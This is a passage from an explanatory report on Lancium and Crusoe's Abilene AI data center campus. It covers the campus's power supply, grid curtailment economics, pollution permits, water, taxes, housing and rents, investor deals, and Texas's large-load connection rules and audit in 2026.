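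Solar panels and batteries on the campus could help. insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) reported that Lancium's plan included both. Lancium's *765 kV* (2025), a filing with the state utility commission, said the company was "building" them. But six months later McNamara told a conference that "we will also build" perhaps the country's largest solar project and largest battery, according to S&P Global's *Data center growth in Texas often comes with generation* (2025). In 2026 Grid Status found few details of the battery, and Epoch AI listed only gas and the grid as power sources.

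| Power source at the Stargate buildings | Size | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| 138 kV substation | 200 MW | Built from 2022, expanded 2024 |
| 345 kV substation | 1,000 MW | At full capacity since March 2026 |
| Gas turbines | 360.5 MW | Looked complete by March 2026 |
| Solar | 1,000 MW | Planned |
| Battery | 1,000 MW for four hours | Planned |

### What it costs to stop AI chips

Abilene's computing equipment alone costs about $590 for every MWh it consumes over five years of constant use. Epoch AI's estimate of $31.2 billion for the campus also includes the land and buildings. Over the same five years, or 43,800 hours, that comes to:

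$31.2 billion ÷ (824 MW × 43,800 hours) ≈ $865 per MWh

The calculation assumes that everything on the site loses its value in five years and that the chips run at full power every hour. The buildings will last longer, so the figure overstates their cost, but it also leaves out interest, staff and electricity, which would raise it. It counts only the power that reaches the computers; with cooling and other losses included, the cost is about $606 per MWh the campus draws.

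Even so, $865 is not a breakeven price like the Bitcoin machine's $125, because Oracle has to pay for its chips whether they run or not. If it stops them for an hour, it loses that hour's revenue. Lancium's slides cite analysts who expect Abilene to earn Oracle more than $10 billion a year. If the campus draws 1,176 MW around the clock, that is about $970 per MWh, nearly eight times the Bitcoin figure.

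If the power price rises to $500 per MWh for an hour, a 100 MW Bitcoin mine gains $37,500 by stopping. An AI data center of the same size would save $50,000 on power but give up about $97,000 in revenue, so it should keep running. Stopping would save it money only if the price went above about $970 per MWh. Texas prices rarely go that high, though they sometimes do during shortages, and a customer with a deadline may not want to stop even then.

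AI computing also creates a problem for the grid that Bitcoin mining did not. Thousands of chips work on one training job, so their power use can jump or drop together. Lancium warned that these swings can disturb the grid's voltage and frequency, and that a swing that is harmless at 200 MW may not be at 1 GW. Its first priority at Abilene is to keep the load steady. It also wants the campus to stay connected during brief voltage dips, because suddenly losing a gigawatt of demand could unbalance the grid.

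### Keeping the chips running on other power

A campus can help the grid by switching some of its chips to its own generators or batteries instead of stopping them. McNamara described this plan in Construction Owners' *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings* and said on-site power could turn large loads into "robust grid assets".

With all ten turbines running, the full campus would need about 816 MW from the grid instead of 1,176, a cut of 31 percent. At a grid price of $500 and Lancium's estimated gas cost of $65, one hour would save:

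360.5 MW × 1 hour × ($500 − $65) ≈ $157,000

The planned battery would add far more. With the turbines, it could carry the whole campus for almost five hours.

So far this is a plan. Neither Lancium nor Crusoe has reported Abilene cutting its draw to help the grid, or said that the campus has registered as a controllable load resource (CLR). In its filing, Lancium proposes to take part as a CLR only at larger campuses it hopes to build later. Floodlight filmed a turbine running at the plant, but the footage does not show why it was running.

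### Air pollution and the permits

When Crusoe runs its turbines more to relieve the grid, the neighbors breathe more exhaust. Omaira Garcia, an Air Force veteran, lives about 500 yards from the plant and can see its stacks from her kitchen. She told Floodlight "We're trapped here" and said she learned of the project only after construction began.

According to Floodlight, the permits set yearly limits for the turbines and diesel generators together: over 1.6 million tons for greenhouse gases and about 1,000 tons for other pollutants. The greenhouse gas limit is consistent with a plant running at full power all year. If each turbine ran for only 200 hours a year, the turbines would emit roughly 2 percent as much.

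Crusoe points to its pollution controls, which use ammonia to turn nitrogen oxides, a cause of lung disease, into nitrogen and water. It says the turbines emit 90 percent less than traditional gas or diesel piston engines. But some of the ammonia escapes. The diesel application proposes emitting 78 tons of nitrogen oxides and 116 tons of ammonia a year.

The main dispute is how Crusoe got permission for the plant. It used two simpler kinds of state permit that require no public notice, public comment or environmental study. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency, told Floodlight that regulators designed one of them for small, common sources such as gas stations and dry cleaners. He argued that splitting the project into a small first application and a large later one could break federal rules, and that "all of this should have been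 rolled into one permit." Kathryn Guerra of the campaign group Public Citizen, who used to work for the state agency, said that people get a say only after the plant is built. The state agency replied that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules.

Buckheit's argument is strongest if the developers had already planned the extra turbines in 2024. Floodlight suggests they had, citing promotional material from May 2025 about 1.2 GW of contracted power. That is weak evidence, because 1.2 GW is the size of the grid connection for the original eight buildings. The complaint about public notice does not depend on when the turbines were planned, since a 360 MW power plant was built beside people's homes without a hearing.

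None of the neighbors whom Floodlight quoted complained of noise. They spoke of dust, trash and traffic.

### Water

The Abilene campus cools its buildings by circulating the same water through sealed pipes and using fans to remove the heat, whereas many data centers evaporate water. Crusoe says each building needs one million gallons from the city to fill the system and about 12,625 gallons a year to top it up. Topping up all eight buildings takes about 101,000 gallons a year, roughly as much as one American household uses.

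These are the company's forecasts, but the design makes them plausible. Epoch AI notes that closed-loop cooling is less efficient than evaporation, so saving water this way uses more electricity.

Crusoe's figures also leave out the water that power plants use. Wind turbines need almost none, but many gas plants evaporate water to cool their steam. At a typical 200 gallons per MWh, supplying a tenth of the campus's yearly electricity from such plants would take about 206 million gallons, roughly 2,000 times the yearly top-up. Most of that water would come from other parts of Texas, so its use would affect the state's water supply more than Abilene's.

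### Taxes and jobs

Abilene's main concession was a series of property tax cuts for the project, most of them 85 percent, which the city council approved during 2025. According to Chow (2026), in *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City*, the developers must in return invest more than $3 billion and employ over 400 people at $57,600 a year each.

Council member Brian Yates argued that without the tax cuts the project would go elsewhere. "It's between $4 million or zero," he said of the city's choice. Economists such as Timothy Bartik doubt that tax cuts decide where data centers go. Abilene had more bargaining power than Yates suggested, because Lancium had already built its first substation there, but Crusoe could have built the later phases on another site.

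The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025), an economic forecast for the project, predicts how much extra property tax the eight buildings will bring each year after the cuts:

| Receives the tax | Extra property tax per year |
|---|---:|
| Abilene's school district | $166.7 million |
| City of Abilene | $21.6 million |
| Taylor County | $20.2 million |

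Oracle gives a higher figure for the city, about $30 million a year. Crusoe says payments from the buildings will equal up to 32 percent of the city's 2025 property tax budget and up to 25 percent of the county's. That is a large gain for a city that, as Chow reports, needs $110 million in street repairs and had $7 million to spend on them.

The school figure overstates what students will get, because Texas reduces its aid to a school district, and can take back some local tax, as the district's property wealth grows. Misty Mayo, who heads the city's development corporation, said in Oracle's *A conversation about growth* (2026) that students would benefit from new facilities. Perryman's totals also include tax from rising home values, so part of the public gain comes from the housing boom that hurts renters.

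The head of the local chamber of commerce told Chow that the city's sales tax revenue in 2025 was already 40 percent above its average for the previous four years. In *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, Hunt, McAfee and Walden (2026) report that a downtown brewery said it had gained customers, while a theater, a coffee shop and a delicatessen said they had not.

Most of the jobs are temporary. Oracle counts 9,000 construction jobs and expects 1,000 long-term ones. Lancium's slides list 30 technical staff per building, or 240 in all. Guards, cleaners and maintenance workers could account for some of the difference between that figure and Oracle's 1,000. Perryman's forecast of 2,350 lasting jobs also includes work at other businesses that the campus would support.

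### Rents and roads

The 9,000 construction workers equal about 7 percent of Abilene's population, and the city was short about 5,600 homes before they came. In February 2026, Chow reported an average rent of $2,395 a month, up $1,000 in a year. Hunt and colleagues reported that it was almost $2,600 by August, higher than in Austin.

Higher rents have benefited landlords and hurt poorer tenants. The housing authority used to place 80 percent of people with rent vouchers within 90 days, but by early 2026 it placed only about half in that time. Abilene Christian University said in June that more than 100 incoming students had nowhere to live. Mike Prado, who works at a homeless shelter, told Hunt and colleagues that families with children were now coming for help. Other factors contributed, including competition for the same homes from three universities and an air base. But the speed of the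 rent increases, along with full motels and trailer parks, suggests that the construction workers are the main cause.

Chow also reports that workers' cars clog the highway to the site every morning and that trucks have damaged roads. Lexi Smith, who lives across the street, said her family's home no longer has value as a residence. "We got taken, we got robbed," she told Hunt and colleagues. Crusoe told Floodlight that it takes such concerns seriously and that its investments are paying for fire trucks, school expansions and road improvements.

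Mayor Weldon Hurt cites the business the project has brought to hotels, restaurants and tradespeople, and the 1,000 new homes the city has approved. Those homes would cover less than a fifth of the earlier shortage. Rents may ease when the construction workers leave, but work on Microsoft's buildings will continue into late 2027. Rosten Callarman, who runs the local Habitat for Humanity, worries about what will follow. He compared the project to the 1980s oil boom, when the industry filled Texas towns and left a few years later.

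## Repeating the model: investors, new campuses and Texas's rules for large loads

### What the investors bought

Lancium's investors are paying for land, leases and grid connections, including many connections the company does not have yet. Lancium does not own the data centers on its Abilene campus or the chips in them.

The investment firm Blackstone bought a stake in Lancium in 2024 for more than $500 million, according to The Star's *Blackstone invests US$500mil in Lancium AI buildout*. Lancium was planning five sites in West Texas with more than 5 GW of data centers, and the investment covered the money it needed to bring them online by about 2028. Lancium also borrowed $600 million in late 2025.

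Nvidia invested in Lancium in August 2026. Lancium confirmed the investment but gave no price. The Information, citing three unnamed people, reported that Nvidia would pay $2 billion for roughly 20 percent of the company. It also reported that Nvidia had agreed to invest $1 billion more as Lancium secured more power, which could raise its stake to around 30 percent, and that Lancium was exploring a stock market listing in 2027 (Jaiswal, 2026, *Nvidia to invest up to $3 billion in Stargate data center developer*).

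The extra $1 billion depends on more campuses reaching milestones such as grid hookups. The reported numbers suggest that Nvidia would not have to pay a higher share price for waiting. The Information put Lancium's value at about $10 billion, including Nvidia's money and Lancium's debt. If the $600 million loan is the only debt, the shares are worth about $9.4 billion after the first payment, and $2 billion buys 21 percent of them. Another $1 billion at the same share price would bring Nvidia to:

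$3 billion ÷ ($9.4 billion + $1 billion) ≈ 29 percent

Those are good terms for Nvidia, which would get the later shares at the old price after Lancium had removed much of the risk.

Nvidia now has a stake in Lancium and also an interest in selling chips to its tenants. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, equipping a single large campus costs almost nine times as much as Nvidia's reported investment. The announcement, carried by BIC Magazine, describes Lancium's campuses as "strategic deployment sites" for Nvidia's technology, but it does not commit tenants to using only Nvidia chips.

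Lancium will also use Nvidia's software to adjust the campuses' power use to the grid's needs. Lancium's own Smart Response software did this for Bitcoin mines, where any machine could stop at any moment. Doing it with AI chips requires knowing which jobs can slow down, and a landlord usually does not have that information.

Blackstone probably controls Lancium. Lancium's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, calls it a "Blackstone portfolio company" in *Kirkland Advises Lancium on Partnership with NVIDIA* and names two Blackstone funds as major backers. But that label does not always mean a majority stake, and neither the law firm nor the announcement gave Blackstone's share. Nvidia would hold a minority stake even after the second payment. McNamara remains chief executive.

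### Leased, planned and built

Lancium says it has 4 GW of leased capacity and a development pipeline of more than 15 GW. A lease commits a customer to a site but doesn't guarantee that the site has power. The pipeline is even less firm, and it may include the 4 GW, since Kirkland & Ellis describes the whole portfolio as "15+ GW".

Three known projects account for about 3.1 GW, assuming that Lancium counts Childress as leased:

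| Project | Size | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| Abilene, Stargate buildings | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings delivered; the other two probably in use |
| Abilene, Microsoft buildings | 0.9 GW | Under construction |
| Childress | 1.0 GW | Announced in July 2026 |
| Other leased capacity | about 0.9 GW | No site named in the Nvidia announcement |
| Rest of the pipeline | 11 GW or more | Planned |

Only the Stargate buildings are in use, so Lancium would have to move much faster to have five sites running by 2028. At a $10 billion valuation, investors are paying $2.5 billion for each leased gigawatt, or less than $0.7 billion for each gigawatt in the pipeline. Whether that price is reasonable depends heavily on how much of the pipeline can get power and when.

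Childress, in northwest Texas, is the first attempt to repeat the Abilene arrangement elsewhere. Crusoe (2026) announced it on 15 July. Lancium owns the 270-acre site, and Crusoe will build for a large technology company it did not name. Crusoe expected to start construction in the third quarter of 2026 and to create more than 100 permanent jobs. The plan includes on-site solar panels and batteries, as Lancium's plan for Abilene did.

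Childress will be a better test of the model than Abilene, where Lancium had a substation before it had an AI tenant. Crusoe called the Childress campus "grid-connected" but did not say whether ERCOT had approved the connection, and Texas stopped approving new connections nineteen days later.

### What Senate Bill 6 requires

The rules that Childress must satisfy come from Senate Bill 6, which Texas enacted in June 2025. The law applies to loads with a peak demand of 75 MW or more, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. A single building at Abilene uses about twice that much.

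Senate Bill 6 requires a developer to tell ERCOT about any backup generators on the site. Under its current application rules, summarized in *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), ERCOT also asks about permits, power purchases and "substantially similar" requests. The last question helps ERCOT find developers who have asked for power in several places but intend to build in only one. The developer must also show that it controls the land, for example with a deed, a lease or an option to buy.

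The developer then has to put up a fee of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Webb (2026) in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*, or $50 million for a campus the size of Childress. Under a draft rule described in Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, a developer that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and recover only 20 percent of what was left of the fee. The other 80 percent, up to $40 million in this example, would go toward lowering other customers' costs.

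Legislators and companies objected to the limit on refunds. They have a good case if the state wants a shorter queue. A large deposit discourages speculative projects from entering, but a developer that has already paid has a reason to stay because it would lose most of the money by leaving.

During a grid emergency, ERCOT can have power cut to loads that connect after 31 December 2025. Only part of the Abilene campus was connected by then. The 200 MW substation, enough for the first two buildings, was in service, but the 1 GW substation was only partly running. The first two buildings therefore appear to be exempt. Whether the other six are exempt depends on whether regulators count from the campus's first connection or from each addition.

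Senate Bill 6 also restricts data centers that connect to existing power plants. Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, told legislators that such arrangements must not stop the grid from using those plants in an emergency (Vegas gives an example in *ERCOT Update*, 2026). The restriction applies only to plants that existed before September 2025, so it would now cover McNamara and Cline's original plan to put computers beside working wind farms, but not a new gas plant like the one for Microsoft's buildings.

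Lancium has generally favored prices and voluntary agreements over orders. In 2022 it asked ERCOT to weigh flexible loads' price bids, and in 2025 it offered to run larger future campuses as controllable load resources (CLRs). An emergency cutoff is cruder because it treats a load that would lose $125 per MWh the same as one that would lose $970. But ERCOT needs some way to act when prices and voluntary cuts have failed.

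### Studying projects together

Before 2026, utilities studied each large project separately. ERCOT explained in slides reproduced in Agentic Infrastructure's *Dispatchable Loads* (2025) that a study could become outdated as soon as another customer nearby signed an agreement. Some utilities signed agreements before finishing the studies. Developers could also start building and then learn that passing a planning study did not give them permission to switch on.

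In June 2026, the Public Utility Commission, which oversees ERCOT, approved a different method. ERCOT would study all qualifying loads of 75 MW or more together, in a first round called Batch Zero. Each project would learn how many megawatts it could draw in each year from 2028 to 2032 and how much it would pay. ERCOT would also identify the new power lines needed to serve them all.

Vegas gave a preliminary count as of 28 July:

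| Position in Batch Zero | Projects | Power requested (GW) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, type still undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible for an allocation | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded for lack of a technical model | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded for lack of a qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

More than half of the requested power had no qualifying study. Base loads are generally the more advanced projects, and officials considered them the most likely to be built by 2032. They total 65 GW, more than two-thirds of the highest demand ERCOT has ever served.

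A project can qualify as base load in several ways, some of which require proof that the developer is serious about building. This proof may include a confirmed customer, contracts with builders, and orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive. The developer may also have to pay for the utility's work in advance. These requirements suit Lancium because it buys land and substations early and leases to companies that can find large tenants.

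Texas's rules for large loads are harder on Lancium's planned campuses. Webb reported that Batch Zero projects could take most of the power available on the grid through 2032, while projects in later batches might wait years for new lines. A planned campus is therefore worth much less to an investor if it is outside Batch Zero. ERCOT's presentations give totals rather than project names, so they do not show how much of Lancium's 15 GW is in Batch Zero.

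### Connecting early in return for curtailment

ERCOT has created a way to shorten the wait. Planners normally assume that a new load will draw its full power at all times. If that demand would overload a line during the busiest hour of the year, the load must wait for a new line, even if the existing one has room the rest of the time.

Agentic Infrastructure proposed in November 2025 that a load should be able to connect as a CLR before the new line it needs is ready. Suppose the existing line can carry 1,000 MW, and its current customers use 600 MW at night and 900 MW on a summer evening. A new 300 MW data center could run at full power all night. On the summer evening, ERCOT would instruct it to take only 100 MW, and its owner would have to stop some chips or get the other 200 MW from batteries or generators. Once the new line was ready, the data center could give up its CLR status and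 take full power at any hour.

ERCOT included a version of this in Batch Zero, called "provisional controllable load resources". Arushi Sharma Frank, an energy investor who helped promote the idea, explained in *Flexible Loads in ERCOT = Provisional CLRs* (Sharma Frank, 2026) that these loads would pay a power price that reflects the congestion they cause. She expected them to use batteries, backup generators or flexible computing when ERCOT told them to cut back.

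The bargain can make sense even for an AI company that would never stop its chips to save on power. A 1 GW campus earning Abilene's estimated $970 per MWh would bring in about $25.5 billion over three years. If the campus would otherwise have to wait those three years for a line, accepting curtailment for 5 percent of the hours would cost it about $1.3 billion in revenue but let it earn the other $24.2 billion.

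The 5 percent figure is only an illustration, and the main drawback is that the real number is uncertain. Agentic Infrastructure's proposal set no limit on how often or how long ERCOT could curtail a load, and the amount of curtailment could grow as other customers arrived. A lender may not accept that uncertainty. Even a campus that agrees to curtailment must wait for upgrades if it would make the grid's voltage unstable.

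With this option, Lancium can use its old Bitcoin mining method to get grid connections sooner. The company has run CLRs since 2020, but its free patent license now lets competitors in Texas do the same.

### The governor's order

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to audit data centers seeking connections before letting any more proceed. Connection requests had reached 474 GW, more than five times ERCOT's record demand, and about 90 percent came from data centers. A year earlier, Abbott had courted the industry and called Texas the "epicenter" of AI development. By August he was running for reelection and led his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, by one point in a poll, Webb reported.

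The same day, ERCOT stopped classifying projects for Batch Zero and stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more permission to switch on. Foley & Lardner read the order as covering data centers of any size, but ERCOT let those under 75 MW continue to connect.

The audit has two parts. In the first, ERCOT checks whether each project meets the Batch Zero rules, using evidence such as contracts, purchase orders and bank statements. It can also inspect sites that are due to switch on before April 2027. Projects that fail or do not reply lose their place.

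The second part concerns the effects on communities. Developers must disclose their tax breaks, power use, water use, owners, and measures to limit noise, traffic and other nuisances (DLA Piper, *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit*, 2026). ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026). Only 17 percent of data centers had replied to an earlier mandatory state survey on water, but the threat of losing a grid connection should help ERCOT get answers.

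Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reported a warning from the energy research firm BNEF that the audit could cost projects up to $15 billion. But ERCOT counted only 17 large data centers and mines, with an eventual demand of 6.6 GW, that had completed all the other steps and were due to switch on by the end of 2026. The immediate harm falls on those 17, and most of BNEF's 49.8 GW must come from projects that were not yet ready for power.

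Lancium is exposed mainly to the delay in Batch Zero. The Stargate buildings already had their substations. Foley & Lardner suggest that the order may not cover sites with no ERCOT connection, which could exempt Microsoft's buildings if they run entirely on their own gas plant. At Childress, a few months without permission to switch on should matter little. If Crusoe started on time and matched the 16 months that Abilene's first building took, it would not need full power until around the end of 2027. A low allocation for 2028, or a place in a later batch, would do much more harm and could also delay Nvidia's second payment.

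### The response, and the position in December 2026

Consumer advocates thought the order did too little. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen called it "another Band-Aid" and said the state had welcomed companies first and left protecting residents for later. Hinojosa wanted a moratorium until the legislature met. Dan Diorio, policy chief of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, was more favorable, telling Webb that a quick review could separate responsible developers from bad ones. Patel (2026) reports in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that other companies, including the Bitcoin miner Mara, pledged to meet Abbott's standards, and that power companies endorsed the batch method.

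Sharma Frank told Webb that the bigger Batch Zero projects had enough financing to last through the audit, but the energy lawyer Landon Lill said smaller developers could not keep theirs in place that long. One of Lill's clients had already asked about getting back its $50,000 per megawatt. If many small projects leave, Lancium will face less competition for the same power lines.

Three days before Abbott's order, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and State Senator Charles Schwertner asked the commission to reject $33 billion worth of extra-high-voltage transmission lines. Such lines could serve data centers as well as oil and gas producers, but many rural residents oppose them. Rejecting them would leave less transmission capacity for campuses like the ones Lancium hopes to build.

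The commission has allowed ERCOT to keep processing projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. ERCOT planned to file its two reports on 10 December 2026, before the commission's meeting on 17 December. ERCOT has paused switching on large data centers until it finishes checking eligibility. The Batch Zero results, with the allocations for each project, are still due on 9 April 2027, but ERCOT has said it may ask for more time.

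When the legislature returns in January 2027, Abbott wants it to require efficient cooling and public reporting of power and water use, and to repeal some of the industry's tax exemptions. DLA Piper notes that the sales tax exemptions for data centers cost the state an estimated $14.6 million in 2014–2015 and are expected to cost $3.3 billion in 2028–2029. Losing the exemptions could cost Lancium's tenants far more than the new grid fees. At the state's 6.25 percent rate, the tax on $26 billion of computing equipment would be about $1.6 billion, compared with a $50 million deposit to connect a gigawatt.
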